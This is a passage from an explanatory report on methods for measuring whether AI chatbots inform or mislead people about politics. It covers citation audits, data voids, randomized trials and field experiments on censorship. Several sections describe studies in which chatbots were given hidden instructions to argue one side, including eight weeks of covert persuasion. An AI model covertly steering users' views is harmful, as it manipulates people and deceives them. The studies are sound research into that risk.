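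FDD's most useful result for other auditors may be a side test in which it sent questions through the companies' interface for software developers. Al Jazeera appeared for 45% of the Gaza questions, compared with 70% in the ordinary chat apps, and Pravda was cited about a fifth as often. Auditors like the developers' interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it, but it may be the wrong product to compare with what the public sees on a search page.

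### Whether the sources support the answer

A chatbot can cite an excellent newspaper for something the newspaper never reported. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked Google's summaries for this error. Over 40 days in spring 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States. Google showed a summary for 13.7% of all searches, 7.5% of those about politics and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

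The researchers used a language model to split Google's summaries into 98,020 factual claims and check each against the pages cited. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of them. Most of these were missing from the cited pages, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. About 6% of claims about politics lacked support. Some of the claims marked unsupported may be supported by social media and video pages, whose text the researchers did not collect. If those pages supported every such claim in the summaries that cited them, the overall rate would drop to about 5.3%.

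Xu and colleagues did not run the same check on newspaper articles, or on notes by people who had read the search results themselves, so these rates have nothing to be compared with. A statement can match its cited source and still be false. In the protest case, a summary that gave only the ministry's death toll and cited the ministry would get a perfect score. Such checks also leave out statements with no usable citation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited source.

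Xu and colleagues did compare the quality of the sources. They scored the sites cited in Google's summaries and the sites in the search results on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, where Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The result depended on how many of the search links they counted.

| Search links counted | Search results | AI summary's citations | AI minus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top link | 0.777 | 0.740 | −0.037 |
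| Top 3 | 0.753 | 0.736 | −0.017 |
| Top 5 | 0.740 | 0.734 | −0.006 |
| Top 10 | 0.696 | 0.730 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 | +0.110 |

The summaries' score differs slightly between rows because each row includes only searches with at least one rated site among both the summary's citations and the search links. The ratings covered about 60% of the summaries' citations and 49% of the search links. Half the links on the full page led to social media, video sites and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the summaries' citations. Someone who opens only the top link gets a slightly more credible site than the summary's average citation, but someone who picks a link at random from the full page gets a much less credible one.

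Xu and colleagues averaged the whole page, so weak links near the bottom lowered search's score. The NPR test also counted the whole page but required only one acceptable link, so each extra link gave search another chance to pass. Two auditors could therefore look at the same results page and disagree about whether AI beats search without either making an error.

### Where reliable pages are scarce

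Wack found that AI tools do worse where reliable sources are scarce. Researchers call these gaps in credible coverage data voids. An audit by Alyukov and colleagues found the same pattern. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than a deliberate Russian effort to feed false text to the models, though 13 prompts is a small basis for ruling out such an effort. The distinction matters less in a country with a controlled press, because a government that silences reporters creates a data void that it can then fill.

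NPR also reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once included in its training text. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 responses from four models about 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Overall, only 3% of responses repeated the falsehood, but another 16% left it unclear whether the story was true.

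The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of these stories. They may have chosen the best-known ones, which other journalists had also covered, so the 17-point difference probably overstates the effect of a single fact-check. However, the models repeated specific wording from published corrections, which is decent evidence that the fact-checks had some effect of their own.

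None of this shows that a chatbot is a worse choice than search when reliable pages are scarce, because search results get worse too. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes an earlier finding that using a search engine can increase belief in misinformation when it has few good links to return. A shortage of reliable pages lowers both A and R, so the gap between them could grow or shrink. NPR notes that Wack's and NewsGuard's audits did not compare AI with web search.

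Chatbots may have one advantage in a void because they can search in several languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunk was in Turkish. The chatbot found it and reported its contents. In the invented country, the hospital's death toll might survive on a foreign site that a search in the national language would miss. It is unknown whether chatbots do this reliably for people who ask in a smaller language. A test in English would be a poor way to find out, because reliable pages are most plentiful in English.

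### An audit against a country's own media

None of the audits described so far scores chatbots in a country's language against that country's own broadcasters or newspapers. The BBC's test used its own journalism as the answer key, so no chatbot could have outscored the BBC. For a user whose alternative is state television, the comparison with local outlets is the one that matters, and a university or foundation could carry it out with existing methods.

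The questions should come from real users. Researchers could ask a few hundred people in the country to donate their chatbot and search histories, then remove identifying details and draw a random sample of the questions about public affairs. Using lists of known falsehoods instead would invite Google's objection again. Sensitive subjects such as police shootings may be rare in the sample, so the researchers should draw extra questions about them and report those results separately.

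They would then put each question to the chatbot several times in one day, using the ordinary app, the national language and a connection inside the country. The same day, they would record the main television bulletins, the biggest newspapers' front pages and leading stories, the first page of search results and the exile site. For background questions, such as how a court works, they would also search each outlet's recent archive. If an outlet had nothing on the subject, they would record that as silence, separately from wrong answers.

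Sampling users' questions favors the chatbot, because it can respond to what people ask, which a news bulletin can't do. But a bulletin also tells viewers about things they wouldn't have thought to ask about, so the audit needs a second sample drawn from the news. Local experts would list each day's most important events, and the researchers would check how many a television viewer would have heard about and how many appeared in the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. The chatbot could do much worse than the bulletin on this sample even if it did much better on the first.

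Blind scoring is difficult because raters can easily tell a television transcript from a chatbot's reply. One solution is to have research assistants reduce every source to a plain list of claims, without names or house style. Two local experts with different political views would then mark each claim as right, wrong or impossible to verify, and note which important facts were missing. They would work from evidence that other people had compiled before anyone saw the answers. Stripping out the style also removes loaded wording, so a smaller group should rate the original texts for tone. In a repressive country, the experts may have to live abroad or remain anonymous.

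The number of questions matters more than the number of chatbots. Suppose the difference between a chatbot and the evening news typically varies by about three facts from one question to the next. With 15 independent questions, the margin of error on the average difference is about 1.5 facts either way, which could hide a real advantage. With 200 questions, the margin falls to about 0.4 facts.

The last step is to weight the sources by audience, and the weights should differ by type of question. For the protest, most users would have watched television. For a question about a disability benefit, suppose 70% would have used the ministry's website, which gives nine of ten relevant facts, and 30% would have asked a relative who knows four. R is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, and a chatbot that gives seven facts falls slightly short, even if it is far better than television on the protest. The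 weights will always be estimates, so the researchers should publish the score for each source. A critic who thinks more users would have read the exile site could then recalculate the result with different weights.

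## Experiments that assign people to a chatbot or to another source

However carefully researchers design such an audit, it scores only texts. To find the belief effect, they have to test people.

Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't isn't enough. The Reuters Institute found that the keenest news consumers are also the likeliest to use chatbots for news, so chatbot users would probably do better on a news quiz even if the chatbot had taught them nothing. An experiment avoids this by letting chance decide who uses what. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, education, interest in politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too large to be chance then comes from the source the researchers gave them:

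belief effect = average result in the chatbot group − average result in the control group

This is the same subtraction as G = A − R, except that it uses people's test results instead of text scores, and R comes from the control group.

### What the control group does

Suppose researchers in the invented country run such an experiment the day after the protest. Participants start out knowing nothing about the protest and remember a third of the facts they encounter.

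| What the control group does | Facts the control group learns | Facts the chatbot group learns | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a chat about something else | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Watches state television | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| Uses the domestic search engine | 1.7 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| Reads the exile site | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The choice of control group also matters in a real experiment. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative American surveys, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people with Google, though they understood the material they had researched better. ChatGPT would have looked like a clear benefit to political knowledge if the only comparison had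 been with the unaided group, but like a slightly different way of doing the same thing if the only comparison had been with Google.

The right control depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. A no-help control suits the users Zu described, who would not have looked anywhere else. It is a poor baseline for people who would have searched, because the chatbot's measured benefit would include everything they could have found anyway.

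### An unrelated chat: experiments on conspiracy theories

Having the control group chat with an AI about an unrelated topic is a stricter baseline than having it do nothing. Both groups talk to an AI, so any difference between them must come from what the conversation was about. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this control to study belief in conspiracy theories. American adults described a theory they found convincing and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it 50 or higher. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory with 336 of them, while 203 others talked to an AI about firefighters, American health care, or cats and dogs.

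Average belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. The control group matters because people selected for giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimated an effect of 13.1 points, with an uncertainty range of 9.7 to 16.5.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with GPT-4 and 1,290 people, varied the model's instructions. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by 11.6 when the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that a chatbot's ability to correct a false belief depends heavily on the evidence available to it. If censors have kept the hospital's death toll out of its training text and search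 results, politeness and fluency probably won't make up for the missing evidence.

Nobody in the control group spent the time reading a good article about their theory or searching for evidence against it, so these results don't establish whether AI is unusually good at correcting false beliefs, although they are often taken to show that it is. Another 364 people received a single AI message written for their particular belief, with no conversation, and this kept an estimated 79% of the effect. A well-chosen article might therefore have much of the same effect, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be similarly effective with comparable evidence. The chatbot was also instructed to challenge the theory, which an ordinary user's chatbot might not do.

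### A fixed text: the California voter guide

Researchers can use a fixed text as the control to hold the facts constant and change only how people get them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave half of 1,463 voters the state's official guide to a ballot measure before California's November 2024 referendums. The other half got a chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini, that answered from the same guide. The measures concerned the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes.

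Chatbot users did 18% better than guide readers on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, and answered them 10% faster. They did no better on basic questions, which the opening of the guide covered. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. But both groups could consult their source during the quiz, so it tested how well they could look things up more than what they had learned. A week later, without the chatbot or the guide, the groups scored the same.

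A trial like this is a poor test of slant, because the chatbot and the control text share any slant. California's guide includes arguments and rebuttals from both sides of each measure. But if the invented country's government built a chatbot on its interior ministry's statements, the chatbot would probably help people find the ministry's death toll faster than the printed statements would. It could therefore do better in such a trial without ever mentioning the hospital's count.

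### A search engine: the British trials

The UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,858 British residents for its trials, but only 1,147 of them took part in the comparison with search, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. These participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each then researched two of the four issues, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again.

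The design has two baselines. The issues that a person didn't research show what would have happened without any research, and the search group shows what would have happened without a chatbot. Compared with the unresearched issues, research of either kind widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32), measured in units of the institute's statistical model rather than points on the seven-point scale. The gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users also finished about two minutes sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes instead of 19.8.

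The institute had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the two sources are equivalent, the interval would have to fit inside that range, but it extends past both ends. The paper mistakenly presents the result as support for equivalence because the interval contains the whole range. The data are consistent with a chatbot having taught people anywhere from about a third less than the average gain of 0.26 to half as much again. The trial is good evidence against a large difference, but a moderate one remains possible.

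The search group also helps explain the change in people's political views. Researching the issues made participants more favourable to progressive statements relative to conservative ones, by 0.23 on the model's scale. People who used search engines shifted by nearly the same amount as people who used chatbots, so the shift seems to come from doing research with either tool. Without a search group, the institute might have reported that chatbots push people to the left. The comparison can't show whether the shift brought people closer to the evidence or whether chatbots and websites share a political lean.

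### Chatbots told to persuade

In a separate trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. For some of them, the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side of the issue or to support whatever the user already believed. These participants ended up about as well informed as those who used the ordinary version (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

This trial had no search group, so the claim that even a persuasive chatbot informs people as well as a search engine combines results from two experiments. The institute also chose at random which side the persuasive chatbot would argue. If the chatbot moved people in opposite directions, those shifts could largely cancel out in the average. A government that controlled a chatbot's instructions would have it argue the same side every time.

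Chatbots can persuade people. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes later research on how chatbots sway political attitudes, conducted with nearly 77,000 British participants by a team that included the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of its own trials for general readers, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but warns that models are becoming more persuasive. The institute acknowledges that it left out models known for strong political bias, which would worry people most in a country with a controlled press.

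### Debated topics: "Search or Chat?"

The British trials measured belief in particular statements. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) examined whether people could argue about a topic after researching it. They predicted that chatbot users would gain fewer new arguments than search users and reason less critically. Participants listed the arguments they knew for and against one of four proposals or opinions, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. They then researched the topic with GPT-5 mini or a search engine built on Brave's results, listed arguments again and explained their own position.

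The results supported neither prediction. On average, chatbot users listed 2.77 new arguments and scored 2.82 out of 4 for reasoning, while search users listed 2.58 and scored 2.85. With only 194 participants, though, the true difference in arguments could plausibly range from 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. Chatbot users took about eight minutes and search users five and a half, whereas in Britain the chatbot users had been quicker. The topics were familiar, so many participants may have had little left to learn.

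About 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly in South Africa, so the study is a useful check on the British result. But all the participants spoke English as their main language, and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree.

Less reassuringly, Yu and colleagues cite work by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, and gave shallower advice that others were less likely to follow. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the British ones, because a person can learn that a claim is false without understanding the subject well enough to explain it to a friend. That distinction matters for the country effect, since people learn much of what they know about politics from other people.

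### India and the limits of a multilingual trial

Trials in languages other than English are more relevant to countries where few people read English. *The News with ChatGPT* describes an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. Supplementary tables in Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* list 270 participants in a Hindi sample and 225 Indians in an English one. These tables appear to come from the same experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people either to read a list of news articles or to discuss the articles with a chatbot. The articles came from Google News or from a search tool built with GPT-4o.

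People who read the GPT-4o list learned hardly any more than people who read the Google list. People who talked to a chatbot scored higher on a knowledge test, by 0.33 standard deviations if it used Google's articles and 0.41 if it used GPT-4o's. So the conversation seems to have mattered much more than the choice of articles. But the researchers had given the chatbot the test questions and told it to guide participants through them. People who read a list had no such guidance, and this alone could explain much of the gap.

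The effect on misinformation is unclear. The abstract of *The News with ChatGPT* says that people who used GPT-4o became worse at telling true from false. But the supplementary tables label this outcome "susceptibility" in one place and "discernment" in another, and the two labels give the result opposite meanings.

The main results also combine all four language samples, so they can't show whether Hindi speakers learned as much as English speakers. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so their results are a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect most Indians.

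*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) examined 397 conversations between 152 people and a similar chatbot. Most were about American politics, and 92, all in English, were about Indian politics. People took a test before and after, but everyone in the analysis used the chatbot, so the study has no baseline. When the chatbot explained more, users tended to become more confident, but they didn't reliably learn more. The researchers describe this as an association, not as cause and effect.

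### Chance assigns the chatbot but not the conversation

In that study, longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge, at least among people who felt able to understand politics. But nobody assigned the length of the conversations, and people who talk for longer may simply be more curious, so the result doesn't show that chatbots should keep people talking.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, argue that this problem affects every experiment with a chatbot. They imagine a trial that randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and gets insults back. Despite the same assignment, their conversations differ because of traits that could also affect their answers to the survey afterwards.

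This could mislead someone in the invented country. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, and 300 of them ask whether the ministry is lying. The chatbot tells those 300 about the video of the unarmed crowd, but the other 700 ask only what happened and never hear about the video.

| | Believed the crowd was unarmed before | Believed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 300 who heard about the video | 70% | 80% |
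| 700 who did not | 20% | 30% |

The 50-point difference in the last column was there from the start, because people who already distrusted the ministry asked the question that brought up the video. Both groups moved by 10 points, but someone who saw only the last column might credit the video with the whole difference. Researchers can adjust for earlier beliefs if they measured them, but not for every trait that leads people to ask different questions.

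The experiment can still establish the effect of being assigned to the chatbot. If average belief stayed at the initial 35% in a control group but rose to 45% among the 1,000, the effect of assignment would be 10 percentage points. That figure includes the effects of whatever these people chose to ask. To isolate the effect of the video, researchers could randomize whether the chatbot mentions it in its opening message. They could also drop the conversation. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read either Wikipedia entries on obscure historical events or accurate GPT-4o summaries, some with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. Everyone in a group read the same version, so the researchers knew exactly what they were testing, but participants couldn't ask questions.

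For anyone deciding whether to pay for a country's access to a chatbot, the effect of assignment is usually the useful one, because real users will also choose their own questions. But that effect is specific to the people in the trial. British volunteers paid to research immigration may ask quite different questions from people who worry that the police could read their chats. A search group is a realistic baseline, but its results also depend on who is searching. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's own narrow queries can reinforce what they already believe, on both Google and ChatGPT.

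### Where search is a fair baseline

In a country with a free press, someone who spends a short session researching a familiar issue with a mainstream chatbot will probably learn about as much as they would with a search engine. The trials are fairly consistent on this point. It is less certain that the person will understand the issue as deeply, and the trials provide little evidence about breaking news. The comparison is also dated, because the British search group used search without AI and many search pages now open with an AI summary.

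This result depends on the search engine having good sources to find. British participants could reach newspapers, universities and government statistics, and the chatbots had been trained on much the same material. In the invented country, both the search engine and the chatbots would be worse, though not necessarily by the same amount. English-language trials may also make chatbots look better than they would in other languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news from six BBC regional services, including the Hindi, Russian and Turkish ones, and found that accuracy differed between regions.

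More importantly, search may be the wrong control. None of the trials described here had a group that watched state television, the most likely alternative for most users in the invented country. A British-style trial there would find an effect of +0.3 facts, and its researchers might report that the chatbot made hardly any difference. By the same arithmetic, the effect for television viewers would be +1.3 facts.

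Researchers also can't assume that the larger figure is right, because it depends on people retaining the same share of what they learn from each source. If years of official warnings about foreign technology had taught viewers to distrust the chatbot, they might retain only a tenth of its six facts (0.6) but a third of television's two (about 0.7). The chatbot would then leave them slightly less informed than television, despite giving them three times as many facts. Only a trial with state television as the control could settle this, and its participants would need to feel safe enough to tell a stranger what they believed about the police.

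## Field studies of chatbots and other sources in ordinary life

A trial with state television as the control would show how much people retain from each source, but the researchers would still choose what participants looked at and when. At home, the same viewers might watch the bulletin over dinner, never ask the chatbot about the police, and hear the hospital's count from a cousin. A field study follows people through ordinary life for weeks or months. Researchers randomly assign who gets a source, or who gives one up, and participants then use whatever sources they like, however they like.

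The belief effect therefore includes people who ignore the source. As a rough rule:

effect of an offer = share who take it up × share of those who raise the subject × effect on those who do

Suppose researchers offer the chatbot to state television viewers in the invented country. About 55% start using it, and 5% of those ask about the protest. Both percentages roughly match how students in a Beijing experiment (described below) responded to an offer of access to foreign news. Those who ask learn 1.3 more facts than they would have from television. The average gain is 0.55 × 0.05 × 1.3, or about 0.04 facts per person offered the chatbot. This calculation leaves out indirect effects, such as people watching less news because they spend their evenings chatting with it.

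The length of a study also matters, because a trial lasting one afternoon can't detect a decline over several weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study, 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed their judgements with an AI. They did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it, on items they hadn't seen, was 15.3% lower than at the start. The size of that decline is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

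### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The best field experiment so far on chatbots and political views took place in the United States. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them to use it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that it would be as familiar as a commercial product. Participants who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences.

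The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group did too, but finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it connects easily to everyday questions about work and money.

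Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.069. The interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

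One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, only 60% of the covert group ever encountered the subject, although they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

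The argument's rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who met the argument was still only 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be a weak argument. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

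The tenfold difference between the two effects is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

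The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment measures the effect of slanting one. In G = A − R, both A and R are chatbots. These results therefore aren't evidence that chatbots hardly affect political views. If using the service had taught both groups a great deal about economics, the measured difference would still have been close to zero. This is the right comparison for judging a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but it can't show what happens when people get a chatbot in place of television or in addition to it.

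It also tests only slant that requires the chatbot to raise the subject. In the protest case, the user raises it by asking what happened. The slanted answer leaves out the hospital's count, so the user sees no argument to be suspicious of. However, few users may ask such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.51% concerned elections or voting.

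Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages and trusted it about as much. Velez and colleagues argue that companies therefore risk losing customers if they try to persuade them covertly. That risk would deter a company with competitors much more than a government that has blocked every foreign chatbot.

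### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

The closest precedent for an AI that offers information a state withholds is the experiment in Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018). In late 2015, they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to get around China's internet censorship and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to such software. The remaining third kept their usual censored sources, so this experiment, unlike the American one, compares a new source with what people would otherwise have had.

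Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students activated the software, whereas 86% of those who won a video-streaming subscription in the same draw activated theirs. Regular users of the software spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and almost none on foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged a random subset of students to read blocked news sites. For two months, they sent these students newsletters listing the sites and explaining how their coverage differed from the domestic press, but hardly anyone responded. For the next two months, they used the newsletters to offer $2.50 for correct answers to questions that students could answer from the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site.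 Many kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week per student with access, counting those who never activated the software as zero.

A few minutes of foreign news a week made a difference. At the end, the encouraged students with access correctly answered 0.9 more of seven questions about recent events that the domestic press had censored and the newsletters had not covered. They did as well as everyone else on events that the domestic press had reported, which suggests that foreign news mostly added to their usual sources rather than replacing them. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests. When the free subscription ended, about 23% paid to renew it.

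Chen and Yang sent the same newsletters to some students without access, to check whether encouragement alone could explain the results. These students' answers hardly differed from those of students who received nothing. The changes therefore depended on being able to read the blocked sites.

Reading foreign news made some beliefs less accurate. Students predicted where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 and earned money for good guesses. Those who had been reading foreign news predicted 3,046 on average, about 317 points below the students with censored news. The index closed at 3,307, so the average prediction was off by about 261 points among the foreign-news readers and about 56 among the others. Foreign news also made students too optimistic about American growth. Judged by accuracy, only some of these changes are improvements, though a government's critics might count them all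 because they run against official optimism.

The most useful lesson for an AI project is that supplying information isn't enough if people don't expect it to be worth having. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Encouraged students came to rate foreign news as more valuable. Chen and Yang think much of the students' initial indifference came from underestimating its value, though they can't rule out other causes such as habit.

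A chatbot might do better than a news site here, because students who opened it for coursework could ask it a political question when one occurred to them, without having to find a newspaper first. But the Beijing students used Google and YouTube every day and still didn't visit news sites. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news even when AI use is widespread. A funder who pays for chatbot access could therefore see heavy use and almost no change in political knowledge.

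The students were also unusual in that most attended an elite university that Chen and Yang describe as the most liberal in China. They may have been more curious about foreign news than the general public, which would make the effect larger than it would be among the public, or better informed to begin with, which would make it smaller. The effects were larger among students who had known less at the start and among those from poorer families.

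### Giving up Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Researchers can also learn what a source contributes by removing people's access to it. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina either to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019 or to keep using them. The week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when discussion of the 1990s war intensifies. The researchers expected that people who deactivated their accounts would feel warmer towards other ethnic groups because they would see less divisive material.

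Instead, those who left had lower regard for other groups, by 0.24 standard deviations. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on a quiz about the week's news, even though they reported spending more time reading news elsewhere online. They were less anxious.

To explain the surprise, the researchers looked at where participants lived. People who left Facebook had spent more time with friends and family. In ethnically mixed towns, leaving made no detectable difference to their attitudes toward other ethnic groups, but in towns dominated by one group, it made those attitudes clearly more negative. For someone in such a town, Facebook may have been one of the few places to meet people from other groups. If so, the effect of leaving Facebook depended on whom people spent time with instead.

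The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The sample was also small, and people dropped out unevenly. Of the 263 people told to leave Facebook, 159 completed the final survey, compared with 194 of the 258 told to stay. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes. Among participants from 2021, however, the effect did depend on offline surroundings in a similar way. The evidence is therefore stronger for this dependence than for the average harm, though neither is settled.

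The same reasoning suggests that in a country with a controlled press, a chatbot's effect could differ between neighbours. For someone whose relatives all watch state television, the chatbot might provide the only other account of events, while a neighbour whose relatives discuss reporting by exiled journalists would lose little without it.

A much larger American experiment shows why researchers should test true and false beliefs separately. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom stopped using the platform for six weeks before the vote. According to a summary on a co-author's website, leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of general news but may also have reduced their belief in online misinformation. A score combining the two did not change significantly, so a chatbot study that reports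 only a combined score could miss the same trade-off.

### Natural experiments on access to AI

Sometimes a government or company suddenly changes people's access to a chatbot or other source for reasons unrelated to what those people believe. Researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere, before and after it. This costs far less than recruiting thousands of volunteers.

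Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy, which gave researchers a chance to study the effects of losing access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose, as did use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The study did not measure what Italians knew or believed, and no known study has.

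The block would have been a weak test of ChatGPT's effect on beliefs anyway. ChatGPT was four months old, few people relied on it for news, and determined users got around the block within days. Detecting an effect on beliefs would have required a very large survey, ideally with a first round of interviews before anybody knew the block was coming.

ChatGPT's launch has a different problem as a natural experiment. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political discussion on Reddit became more ideologically polarized after the launch. The researchers found no such change when they tested false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier. But they interpret the result as a change in the composition of the discussion, not in individuals' underlying ideologies. Posts are a poor measure of belief in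 any case, because people can use ChatGPT to write them.

Evidence from the removal of a conventional source also gives little reason to expect large effects. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) examines the European Union's ban on Russian state outlets by comparing Twitter users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland. The slant of posts by users who had interacted with the outlets changed at first, but from the sixth day the difference was no longer statistically significant. The share of their posts that were pro-Russian didn't noticeably change. These users may have found the same material elsewhere, or their views may never have depended much on the outlets.

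Staggered launches look more promising. A company might add one country's language in spring and a neighbouring country's in autumn, which would give researchers six months to compare the two populations. They would need to survey both countries before the first launch and allow for people who already used the chatbot in English. Countries that have blocked a chatbot from the start offer no such before-and-after comparison until they lift the block. No known study has used either kind of change to measure political knowledge.

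There is almost no field evidence on how AI affects beliefs in countries with low press freedom. No published trial appears to have randomly offered people in such a country an AI chatbot and then compared their political knowledge with that of people who kept their usual sources. The Beijing experiment measured beliefs but had no chatbot. *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns* (Minson, Erlich and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Russia, also without a chatbot, that randomly varied emails inviting about 260,000 people to watch an uncensored video about the invasion of Ukraine. Most messages written by behavioural experts did no better than the controls, but the best one nearly doubled engagement with the video, and it worked again six months later. This is useful evidence about demand under censorship, but it doesn't show whether people who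 clicked on the video believed it.

### The missing trial

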